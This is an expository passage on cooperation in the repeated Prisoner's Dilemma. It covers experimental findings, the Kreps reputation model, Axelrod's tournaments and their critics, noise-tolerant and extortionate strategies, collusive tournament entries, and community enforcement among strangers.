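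Almost none of this was visible in the subjects' first game. With R at 40, for example, 54% cooperated in the first round at δ = 1/2 and only 37% at δ = 3/4, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Subjects learned to respond to a longer expected future by playing the game many times, so earlier experimenters may have got equivocal results because they stopped too soon.

To find out how general the pattern was, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers for their survey, which the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2018. The data covered 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. One or both of them had co-authored the papers that supplied 73% of the subjects, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. First-round cooperation was:

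| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equilibrium with constant cooperation | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Such an equilibrium exists | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation varied widely around these averages. At δ = 7/8, one set of payoffs produced 86% cooperation in the seventh game, while another with a much worse sucker's payoff produced only about a third, although both allowed a cooperative equilibrium. In one experiment that used the equivalent of the standard payoffs with S lowered to −15, cooperation was very low even though δ was 3/4, well above the equilibrium threshold of 1/2.

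When a cooperative equilibrium existed but cooperation wasn't risk dominant, experienced subjects cooperated about as little as people do in a single round. Risk dominance didn't guarantee that most of them would cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player who thought the other was unlikely to cooperate, as it would be with the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether the minimum probability a player must assign to the other cooperating predicts cooperation better than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures were almost perfectly correlated in their data.

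Beliefs also help explain why similar groups can end up with very different levels of cooperation. A subject whose last partner had opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next game, usually with a different partner. If the last game had run for fifteen rounds instead of five, the subject was 6 points more likely to do so. When a group starts close to the necessary belief, a few friendly partners or long games could tip it towards cooperation, and a few bad experiences could tip it the other way.

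The subjects also conditioned their cooperation on what their partners did, as the theory requires. Most of their play fits three strategies: always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. These three made up the majority of strategies in 15 of the 17 conditions where researchers had estimated or elicited them. Many people use tit for tat even though its retaliation isn't subgame perfect, and very few always cooperate.

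### Why a known last round changes the theory

Every cooperative equilibrium so far has relied on the chance of another round. If both players know that round ten is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in round nine, and so on back to round one. This reasoning is called backward induction.

In any Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game, not just a subgame-perfect one, both players defect in every round they actually play. Suppose someone sometimes cooperated in an equilibrium, and consider the last round in which that happened. The player cooperating there could instead defect in that round and every later one. It would gain at least 1 point in that round and still earn at least 1 point in each later round, which is all mutual defection would have given it. Since the player could gain by switching, this could not have been an equilibrium.

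Even when the length is known, always defecting is not dominant, because it does badly against tit for tat. The argument therefore depends on what the players believe about each other. In round ten, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that it should defect. In round nine, it must also believe that the other player will defect in round ten whatever happens. In round eight, it must believe that the other player believes the same about it, and each earlier round requires a further belief about the other player's beliefs. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a tiny departure from common knowledge of the game's length makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

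### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the length common knowledge and introduced doubt about one of the players instead. In their main model, the column player thinks there is a small probability ε that the row player can only play tit for tat. Otherwise the row player is an ordinary one who wants the highest total, and who knows about the column player's doubt. The argument has four steps:

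1. If the row player ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, both players know that it is ordinary. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both defect until the end.
2. The column player can cooperate until the row player first defects, and then defect for good. Compared with mutual defection, this gains 2 points a round if the row player is using tit for tat. If not, it costs at most 1 point. With 500 rounds left and ε at 0.01, the column player has an expected gain of 10 points against a possible loss of 1.
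3. Cooperation by the column player is valuable to an ordinary row player as well, but it ends once the row player reveals itself. With many rounds left, the row player does better to imitate tit for tat than to take a few extra points at once.
4. Both kinds of row player now behave identically, so the column player learns nothing from seeing the row player cooperate. Its doubt stays at ε until the game is nearly over.

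Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. They also showed that all the defection comes near the end, if we exclude equilibria that both players could improve on. With the standard payoffs, by their formula, it can occur only in the last 3 + 6/ε rounds, or 603 rounds when ε is 0.01. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the players would then cooperate for at least the first 9,397.

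This guarantee is weak in a short game. The formula guarantees some cooperation in ten rounds only if ε is above 6/7, which is a large doubt. The players might well cooperate for longer than the formula guarantees, since Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are not tight. But a proof about very long games doesn't by itself explain cooperation in the short ones that most experimenters use.

Whether doubt supports cooperation also depends on what the players are unsure about. If the column player suspected that the row player might always cooperate, it would still do best by defecting. Tit for tat works in the model because it rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Kreps and colleagues also considered a doubt about payoffs, in which each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. This can support cooperation until the last few rounds, but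 only if both players have the doubt. Even then, there is another equilibrium without long-run cooperation, whereas in the tit-for-tat model, long games produce cooperation in every equilibrium.

In one variation, the column player knows that the row player is ordinary, but the row player isn't sure that the column player knows. The row player imitates tit for tat, hoping to deceive the column player. The column player pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation.

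### What people do when they know the end

Andreoni and Miller tested the Kreps model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well. As their subjects gained experience, they cooperated for longer before first defecting. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had earlier found that cooperation instead ended sooner with experience, and they interpreted this as subjects learning to reason backwards.

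In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel explained how both results could occur. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University. Their students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner, and knew that every game would last four rounds in some sessions and eight in others. Some students had "easy" payoffs, while others had "difficult" ones, with a higher temptation payoff and a lower sucker's payoff. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of the four combinations.

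First-round cooperation instead varied widely, rising to nearly 90% in eight-round games with easy payoffs and declining with experience in four-round games with difficult payoffs. The other two combinations were more informative. Embrey and colleagues had chosen the payoffs so that, in both the eight-round difficult game and the four-round easy one, cooperating was worthwhile if a player thought the partner had at least a little over a 40% chance of cooperating. If people cooperate in longer games because they struggle to reason back through more rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. But first-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both, with no significant difference. A longer game seems to encourage people to start by cooperating mainly because successful cooperation brings gains over more rounds, while the possible loss from trying it stays the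 same.

The end of each game was different. Subjects gradually learned threshold strategies, Embrey and colleagues' term for cooperating until a chosen round, as long as the partner does, and defecting from then on. Inexperienced players often defected early and then went back to cooperating. As they stopped doing this, the average first defection came later, even though they were not planning to cooperate for longer. Among players who had settled on threshold strategies, the first defection came earlier with experience. The best reply to a partner who will defect from round seven is to defect from round six, and once enough players have learned to do that, the best reply is to defect from round five.

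Cooperation unravels from the last round backward, as backward induction predicts, but slowly. In the easy eight-round games, it began to fall sharply after six rounds in subjects' early games and after four or five in their later ones, but first-round cooperation was still not falling by the thirtieth game. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject's choices and used it to simulate much longer experience. Cooperation kept declining, but when the payoffs and length had favoured it at the start, a fair amount could remain even after a very large number of games.

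Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' answers were generally accurate, and they expected play to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one. That makes it less likely that people cooperate early in a fixed-length game simply because they have overlooked the last round. A player whose partner will probably cooperate for several more rounds would lose points by defecting from the start.

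## Which strategies do well, and does the ranking hold when the opponents change?

When future payoffs matter enough, no strategy in the repeated game is best against every opponent. A tournament ranks strategies by their total score against all the entrants, so changing the entrants can change the winner.

Suppose that always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger each play ten rounds against every entry, including a copy of themselves. Tit for tat and grim trigger share first place. But if someone enters a second copy of always cooperate, always defect wins:

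| Total score | One entry of each | Always cooperate entered twice |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 88 | 138 |
| Always cooperate | 90 | 120 |
| Tit for tat | 99 | 129 |
| Grim trigger | 99 | 129 |

The extra entry gives always defect 50 more points and gives each of the others 30.

### How much Axelrod's results depended on the field

In Axelrod's first tournament, the top eight programs were all nice and earned about 600 points when they played each other. Their order depended mostly on how they scored against two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat earned 597 points against each. No other nice program did well against both. The runner-up, for example, earned 601 against one but only 310 against the other.

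Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reused the match scores from that tournament in a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for every possible division. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. In a tournament among only the eight nice programs, tit for tat tied for last place.

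By the published match scores, however, the winner of that smaller tournament finished fewer than ten points ahead of tit for tat, out of more than 4,000. Programs that never defect first score almost the same when they play only each other, so this result is weak evidence that tit for tat is a poor strategy and better evidence that the kingmakers determined the original ranking.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored, as most sports do. Tit for tat came last, since it can never outscore an opponent. Joss, which occasionally defected, outscored 12 of its 14 opponents but came only twelfth on points. Rapoport and colleagues consider either criterion reasonable, but a player who wants to finish ahead of its partner, rather than earn as much as possible, isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally good for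 that player because both end in a tie.

Rapoport and colleagues' point about payoffs is harder to answer. Axelrod used only one set of payoffs, and they cite a long series of simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

The second tournament has held up better. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code of all 63 programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Some of the programs choose at random, so Axelrod's single run could have come out differently. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in Axelrod's run, won 31%. It mostly plays tit for tat, but it also tries to break out of runs of retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it checks whether its partner is playing at random or defecting too often to be worth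 cooperating with.

Knight and colleagues then added programs from a modern library of 209 strategies that had not been in the original tournament. Tit for tat won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. When all 209 entered at once, the best original program was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and tit for tat ranked lower. A few newcomers make little difference because the original field suited tit for tat. The original programs cooperated in 75% of their moves, and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with the previous winner.

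### Binmore's critique of tit for tat

Axelrod had anticipated the objection that the mix of programs in his tournament was arbitrary. He simulated a population in which each program's share grew or shrank according to its score, so that successful programs met weak ones less and less often. Hoffmann (2000) reports in *Twenty Years on* that programs that reciprocated cooperation made up about 75% of the population after a thousand generations, and that tit for tat was the most common of them. Axelrod took this as strong support for tit for tat as a model of human cooperation, but Binmore thinks the simulation supports much less.

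John Nachbar had already raised a more basic problem in 1992. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair, so his simulated programs were playing games of fixed length. With every possible strategy present, the population should have ended in constant defection, because cooperation unravels backward from a known last round. Nachbar's simulations of two-round and six-round games did end that way. Binmore accepts the point but doesn't think it overturns Axelrod's result, because nobody had submitted a program that exploited the last rounds. Bruce Linster reran the simulation with an infinitely repeated game and got similar results.

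Binmore relies more on Linster's closer look at the final population. Tit for tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. The outcome also depended on each strategy's starting share. Tit for tat finished as the most common strategy in five of the six sets of starting shares Axelrod tried, but only about a quarter of the time when Linster explored the possible starting shares systematically.

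Linster also replaced Axelrod's 63 programs with all 26 strategies that can be written as finite automata with at most two states. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit for tat and grim trigger each need two states, and always defect needs one. From a wide range of starting points, grim trigger ended up with more than half of the population, although it never cooperates again once its partner defects and had done badly in Axelrod's second tournament.

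Grim trigger does better than tit for tat against automata that don't retaliate. One of the 26 automata defects in the first round and then always cooperates. Over ten rounds against it, tit for tat retaliates once, then cooperates, and earns 29 points, while grim trigger keeps defecting and earns 45. Forgiveness is valuable when a partner would otherwise keep retaliating, but this automaton never retaliates, so forgiving it loses tit for tat 16 points.

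Binmore also questions the advantage of niceness, the property Axelrod found most closely linked to success. Axelrod had used a genetic algorithm, which creates new strategies by recombining and randomly altering successful ones. In 11 of his 40 runs, strategies that tried to exploit their partners were thriving at the end. Axelrod expected them to die out once they had eliminated the strategies they exploited. Daniel Probst later ran far more simulations for far longer. According to Binmore, Probst found that tit for tat and similar strategies did well at first, but the exploiters won in the long run.

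The simplest of these exploiters, which Binmore calls tat for tit, defects until its partner defects too, then cooperates until its partner defects again. Against always cooperate, which never retaliates, it defects every round and earns 5 points each time. Two tat-for-tit players both defect in round one, then cooperate from then on. Over ten rounds they earn 28 points each, only 2 fewer than two tit-for-tat players earn.

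When tat for tit meets tit for tat, they repeat a three-round cycle: tat for tit exploits tit for tat, both defect, and then tit for tat exploits tat for tit. Over ten rounds, tat for tit earns 23 points and tit for tat earns 18. Each strategy therefore does best when most of its partners use the same strategy. In a population with only these two, tit for tat takes over if its starting share is above about 59%, and tat for tit takes over if that share is lower.

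Axelrod's reply, that exploiters run out of victims, is correct for always defect, which earns little once the unconditional cooperators are gone. But tat for tit can sustain itself by cooperating with its own kind. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, answered a related claim by biologists who favoured the same strategy under the name Pavlov. They added it and three other strategies to Axelrod's original population and concluded that it "is not robust". Binmore responds that they showed only that one population tends towards a different equilibrium. The equilibrium with tat for tit still exists, and other starting populations would lead to it.

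Binmore is right that Axelrod's results don't show that tit for tat is the best strategy in general. He also claims that exploiters win in the long run, but says this requires a small but steady supply of victims. Hoffmann reviews simulations with conflicting results. Some led to lasting reciprocity, others led to defection, and his own alternated between the two.

The alternation occurs because unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else in a population of tit-for-tat players, so they can spread by chance. Once they exceed about 44% of the population in a ten-round game, a constant defector earns more than the tit-for-tat players do. Hoffmann cites a theoretical result by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum suggesting that, under normal conditions, no strategy can resist every invasion forever. The outcome of a long simulation may therefore depend on which new strategies keep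 appearing.

### When players make mistakes

Axelrod's programs always carried out the moves they chose. If errors sometimes switch a player's move from cooperation to defection, or the reverse, tit for tat does poorly even against a copy of itself.

After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round, until one of them makes another mistake. They return to mutual cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates by accident. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting, at 1 point each a round, until a further mistake sets them alternating again.

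These two accidents are equally likely, so mistakes are as likely to make things worse as better. In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half with one defecting and the other cooperating, and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round.

Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would earn the same. Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't raise the long-run average. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so a game of ten rounds usually has none.

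Generous tit for tat reduces the damage by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Forgiving more often restores cooperation faster but also makes deliberate defection more attractive. At the standard payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, the expected loss falls to 3(1 − g), which is at least 2 as long as g is no more than a third, so researchers usually have generous tit for tat forgive one defection in three. This calculation assumes that the game is almost certain to continue. If the probability of another round, δ, is 0.9, a player can forgive only about 26% of defections before its partner gains by defecting.

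Win-stay, lose-shift, which is Rapoport and Chammah's Simpleton rule, repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. It amounts to tat for tit, but opens with cooperation. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, so the disruption lasts two rounds.

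| | Long-run average for two copies, with 1% of moves going wrong | Average against always defect, with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives one in three) | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.5 |

Both repairs make a player easier to exploit. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in every other round against a constant defector. At the standard payoffs, a player who defects on it once gains 2 points and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting raises the player's expected score if the game might end before that round. If T were 4 instead of 5, the gain would be only 1 point and the strategy would be much safer.

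Win-stay, lose-shift also has an advantage over tit for tat in an evolving population. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading as they can among tit-for-tat players, where their spread lets constant defectors invade. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that the strategy succeeded in long evolutionary simulations with mutation. Wu and Axelrod called it fragile, but they had tested it mainly against strategies descended from Axelrod's tournament field, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

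Wu and Axelrod instead recommended generosity when the other players have not adapted to mistakes, and contrition when they have. A contrite tit-for-tat player who defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without answering it, so the exchange ends after a single retaliation. The player still retaliates against deliberate defectors as ordinary tit-for-tat would.

Mistakes also changed the rankings in Knight and colleagues' reconstruction of the second tournament. When they introduced mistakes into 1% of moves, several programs from the middle of the table rose to the top, and Borufsen's program beat tit for tat but finished only tenth. In the field of 272 programs, one of the 1980 entries came fifth when 1% of moves were mistakes and third when 5% were. Some of Axelrod's entrants had apparently built in safeguards against mistakes, which their tournament did not test.

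### What people do about mistakes

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play repeated games with a continuation probability of 7/8. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move. They saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one.

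Cooperating cost a player a fixed amount and gave the partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, the game had no cooperative equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. When the benefit was 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, they cooperated in 49% to 61%.

Most players gave their partners the benefit of the doubt. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player, and the computer reversed some moves, players kept cooperating 66% of the time after a steadily cooperative partner first defected. The figure was 42% when the computer reversed no moves. Many players explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

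Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using. Tit for tat, a favourite in experiments without mistakes, accounted for less than 10% in each condition with a cooperative equilibrium. More people waited for two or three defections before responding. Some then punished briefly and cooperated again, as in "tit for two tats", while others defected for good. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even in a condition where it was an equilibrium. They had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate right after both sides had defected.

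Waiting for a second defection leaves a strategy open to exploitation. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates unless someone makes a mistake. At the standard payoffs, the alternator averages 4 points a round and tit for two tats averages 1.5. For this reason, tit for two tats was not an equilibrium in any of the conditions. Patient strategies still did well in the experiment where the payoffs favoured cooperation, apparently because few of the other players exploited them.

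### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a more systematic way to take advantage of a partner. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains their basic result, which is that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortionate strategy enforces

own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P).

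When the extortion factor χ is above 1, the extortioner gains χ points over mutual defection for every point the partner gains. When χ is 1, the two players' average scores are equal, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy amounts to tit for tat.

With the standard payoffs and χ at 2, one such strategy cooperates with these probabilities:

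- 8/9 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the partner defected
- 1/3 after it defected and the partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in three rounds out of four. It averages 3.5 points and the partner averages 2.25. These are 2.5 and 1.25 points more than each would get from mutual defection, so the extortioner's gain is twice the partner's. The partner can lower the extortioner's average only by lowering its own, and no other reply would earn the partner more than 2.25. A partner who cares only about its own score should therefore always cooperate.

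Extortion works much less well on partners who don't adapt in this way:

| Partner | Extortioner's long-run average | Partner's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

In an evolving population, strategies spread according to how much they earn, not how much they outscore their partners. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often, and in those matches they earn 1 point a round. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other. Even an unconditional cooperator earns 2.25 against an extortioner, more than another extortioner would, so a population of extortioners can't keep cooperators out.

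Extortion can succeed when one side learns and the other stays fixed. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against programs. When the games were long enough and people knew that their partner was a program, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. By the end, over half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing this may have mattered because there is little point in punishing a partner that can't learn from punishment.

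### Programs trained to win, and teams that cheat

Researchers can also have a computer search for strategies instead of inventing them. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained several types of program by repeatedly altering them and keeping the versions that scored best against a large collection of opponents. They ran a tournament between 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. Trained programs took the top 11 places by median score, and tit for tat never won.

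The best trained program was a table with 64 entries. It chose its move from the partner's first two moves and both players' last two, and it averaged 2.96 points a round. Like the other leading programs, it never defected first and quickly learned to retaliate against weaker opponents. Training that aimed only at a high score therefore produced two of the properties that Axelrod praised, but it did not produce clarity. A program with dozens of separate rules is hard for a partner to understand, and most of the trained programs used more of the history than tit for tat does.

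These programs had trained against many of the strategies they later faced, which gave them an advantage. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. When they reversed 5% of moves, a program that its designer had built to cope with mistakes came first, ahead of two that had trained with mistakes, but it didn't win when they reversed 1%. The 64-entry table also came first in Knight and colleagues' later field of 272, but most of that field came from the same library.

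The aim of training mattered as much as the opponents. Harper and colleagues trained some programs to take over a simulated population rather than to score well. Two of these learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets a program recognise copies of itself. They were among the programs that outscored the most opponents, along with constant defectors and extortioners. None of the top 15 programs by that measure was among the 15 with the highest scores.

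A team from Southampton University won an anniversary tournament in 2004 with a similar trick. The organisers allowed people to submit several programs and received more than 220 entries. The team's programs recognised each other by a coded sequence of opening moves. Some of them then cooperated while a chosen program defected, which raised its score at the expense of their own. In a match of 200 rounds, the chosen program could collect nearly 1,000 points from each helper, compared with 600 from mutual cooperation.

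*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies (2020)* quotes the complaint that the team's signalling violated the spirit of the game, because the prisoners are not supposed to communicate. But the code consisted entirely of legal moves, and any player can send signals that way. The team's advantage was that its programs shared a single interest. A helper earned almost nothing, which no self-interested player would accept. Each sacrifice earned the pair 5 points a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. The sacrifices lowered the team's total score, but the team won because the organisers gave the title to the best single program.

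## When does defection stay the best move in the whole game?

Always defecting does poorly against tit for tat and grim trigger because they answer defection with defection, but in some games no response is strong enough to make cooperation the better choice.

With the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 2 points in the current round if the other player cooperates and 1 point if the other defects. It pays only if it improves the later rounds by at least that much:

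δ × (value of later rounds after cooperating − value of later rounds after defecting) ≥ cost of cooperating now.

Defection is dominant in the whole game when cooperating can't give a player a higher total payoff against any strategy the other player could use. A known last round doesn't guarantee this, because a tit-for-tat partner still copies the player's previous move in every round after the first, so cooperating early can raise the player's total.

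### When the future counts for too little

A player who always defects earns at least 1 point in every later round, and nobody can earn more than 5. Cooperating now can therefore improve each later round by 4 points at most, which makes it worth at most 4δ/(1 − δ). The lowest possible cost of cooperating is 1 point, so always defecting is the best reply to every strategy if

4δ/(1 − δ) < 1, or δ < 1/5.

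At δ = 1/5, a game lasts 1.25 rounds on average. For other payoffs, the limit on δ is m/(m + T − P), where m is the smaller of T − R and P − S.

When δ is above 1/5, cooperating in the first round earns more points than always defecting against at least one partner. This partner defects in round one, then cooperates for ever if the player cooperated in that round and defects for ever if not. At δ = 1/4, a player who cooperates once and then always defects can expect 1.67 points, compared with 1.33 from defecting throughout. No self-interested player would behave like this partner, which lets itself be exploited for the rest of the game. But a dominant strategy must be a best reply to every possible strategy, including foolish ones, so a strategy can stop being dominant because of partners that nobody is likely to meet.

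More becomes possible as δ rises:

| δ | What becomes possible above this value |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | Cooperating pays against some partner that opens by defecting |
| 1/4 | Two players can take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium |
| 1/3 | Cooperating pays against some partner that opens by cooperating |
| 1/2 | Grim trigger can sustain constant cooperation |

When δ is between 1/5 and 1/2, then, defection is not dominant in the whole game, but constant cooperation is not an equilibrium either. People can learn to defect almost always even when defection isn't dominant, as they did in Dal Bó and Fréchette's only condition without a cooperative equilibrium. In that condition δ was 1/2, and defection would have been dominant only if δ were below 0.34.

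### A defection that disarms the other player

Patience normally favours cooperation because a patient player has more to lose from retaliation. This changes if a defection can leave the other player unable to retaliate, as when one business partner gains sole control of the firm's money.

Suppose such a defection earns 5 points in the current round and x points in every later round, whatever the other player does. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 5 + 9x, while lasting cooperation is worth 30, so defection is the better choice if x is above 25/9, or about 2.8 points a round. This threshold is below the 3 points a round that cooperation earns because the 2 extra points from the current round make up for a small loss in each later round.

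The minimum x rises with δ. It is 1 point at δ = 1/2, 2 points at 2/3 and 2.98 at 0.99, but never reaches 3. If a player can secure more than 3 points a round by disarming its partner, betrayal is the better choice however patient the player is, and its advantage grows with patience. When x is 4, disarming a cooperative partner earns 3 points more than lasting cooperation at δ = 1/2, 11 more at 0.9 and 101 more at 0.99.

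This is still not enough for dominance. Against a partner who always cooperates, ordinary defection is worth 50 points at δ = 0.9, so a player does worse by disarming that partner for 4 points a round. Disarming at once is the best reply to every strategy only if x is 5, which means the other player can only cooperate afterwards. It is then dominant at every δ. The lower figure of 2.8 matters more in practice, because a player can't earn more than 3 points a round for long against tit for tat or grim trigger.

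Placing more value on the future can also make cooperation harder in economic models of armed conflict, which are not Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that two well-informed, rational sides may fight even though settling would be better in the short run, because peace means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage whose rewards compound. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds that the waste from conflict increases with the value both sides place on the future and with the effectiveness of fighting.

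McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the idea in a laboratory. The players could not make binding agreements about arms, and their later positions depended heavily on whether they had fought or settled. As the future became more important, they chose destructive conflict more often. A more important future had the opposite effect in Dal Bó's experiments with the ordinary game, because players of that game can't win anything that lasts.

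### Waiting for the chance

Suppose a player knows that it can't disarm its partner until round eleven. Let x be 4 and δ be 0.9, and let the partner use grim trigger. If the player defects in round ten, it gains 2 points at once. But the partner will then be defecting when the player disarms it in round eleven, so the player earns 1 point in that round instead of 5, an expected loss of 3.6. Defecting earlier loses even more points. The player therefore does best to cooperate for ten rounds, and if the partner defects first, the player has the same reason to retaliate as anyone else.

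Until round eleven, this player makes the same moves as one who would never take the chance. A partner who thinks that one player in ten is waiting like this should still think so after ten rounds of cooperation, or after a thousand, because cooperation changes the estimate only if one kind of player is more likely to cooperate than the other. In Kreps and colleagues' model, an ordinary player who imitates tit for tat also makes the same moves as a real tit-for-tat player until near the end.

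The partner could test the player by offering it a small chance to disarm the partner. But if taking the offer secured only 2 points a round, it would be worth 23 points in total, and a player waiting for a better chance would decline it, as a loyal player would. An offer good enough to tell the two apart would expose the partner to the loss it fears.

The partner may cooperate even if it is certain that the other player is waiting for a chance to strike. If it knows which round the chance will come in, cooperation unravels backward from that round, as it does from a known last round. But suppose the chance has a 10% probability of arriving in each round, the partner can't strike first, and its treatment afterwards doesn't depend on how it behaved before. Up to and including the round in which the other player strikes, the partner can expect 14.2 points from cooperating and 8.9 from defecting,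 so both players cooperate until the chance comes. If the partner could also strike first, it would have a reason to do so early.

### Changing partners

When players change partners after every round, a defector may never meet its victim again. With the standard payoffs, grim trigger deters a player who can expect at least one more round with the same partner. If δ is 0.9 and N players are randomly paired in each round, a player can expect 9/(N − 1) more rounds with its present partner. Retaliation by the victim alone is therefore enough in a group of up to ten, if the players can recognise each other. In a larger or anonymous group, players other than the victim also have to react to the defection. If defecting could never affect anyone's later play, it would be dominant at every δ.

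Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved that a group of strangers can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what happened in their own rounds. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everyone. A defection therefore spreads through the group until it reaches the person who started it.

In a group of four with the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, the process is short enough to calculate:

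1. One player defects and infects its partner. Two of the four are now infected.
2. In the next round, the two infected players meet each other with probability 1/3, and nothing changes. With probability 2/3, each meets an uninfected player, and the whole group is then infected.
3. After that, everyone defects for ever.

The first player to defect can expect 17.4 points, compared with 30 from cooperating. The deterrent is also credible, because the first victim can expect 13.8 points if it starts defecting immediately, but only 12.9 if it cooperates once more to slow the spread of defection and defects after that.

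That second comparison becomes a problem in large groups. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, a set of notes on these models, that a victim who believes only one or two people are infected has a good reason to keep cooperating, which is to preserve a group that is still mostly cooperative. But if victims won't retaliate, the threat of punishment disappears. Kandori solved this by assuming that S, the sucker's payoff, is low enough that victims won't risk cooperating with another infected player. The loss this requires becomes implausibly large as the group grows. Oddly, a lower S helps sustain cooperation here by making victims willing to punish, even though it makes cooperation riskier with a fixed partner.

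Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for a low S by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all infected players go back to cooperating. In Pei's account of the proof, the chance of this amnesty is set so that a player in a healthy group is exactly indifferent between cooperating and starting an infection. One more infected player does less damage when others are already infected, so someone who has met a defection strictly prefers to defect. Players are therefore willing to cooperate in a healthy group and to punish after a defection, for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and any group size, as long as they are patient enough.

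Ellison also showed that very patient players don't need the random number. They can treat rounds 1, 3, 5, ... as one game and rounds 2, 4, 6, ... as another, and punish a defection only within the game where it happened. With δ at 0.9, each game has an effective δ of 0.81, and splitting the rounds into more games lowers it further. The effective δ can then be low enough that players don't want to stop an infection, but still high enough that they don't want to start one.

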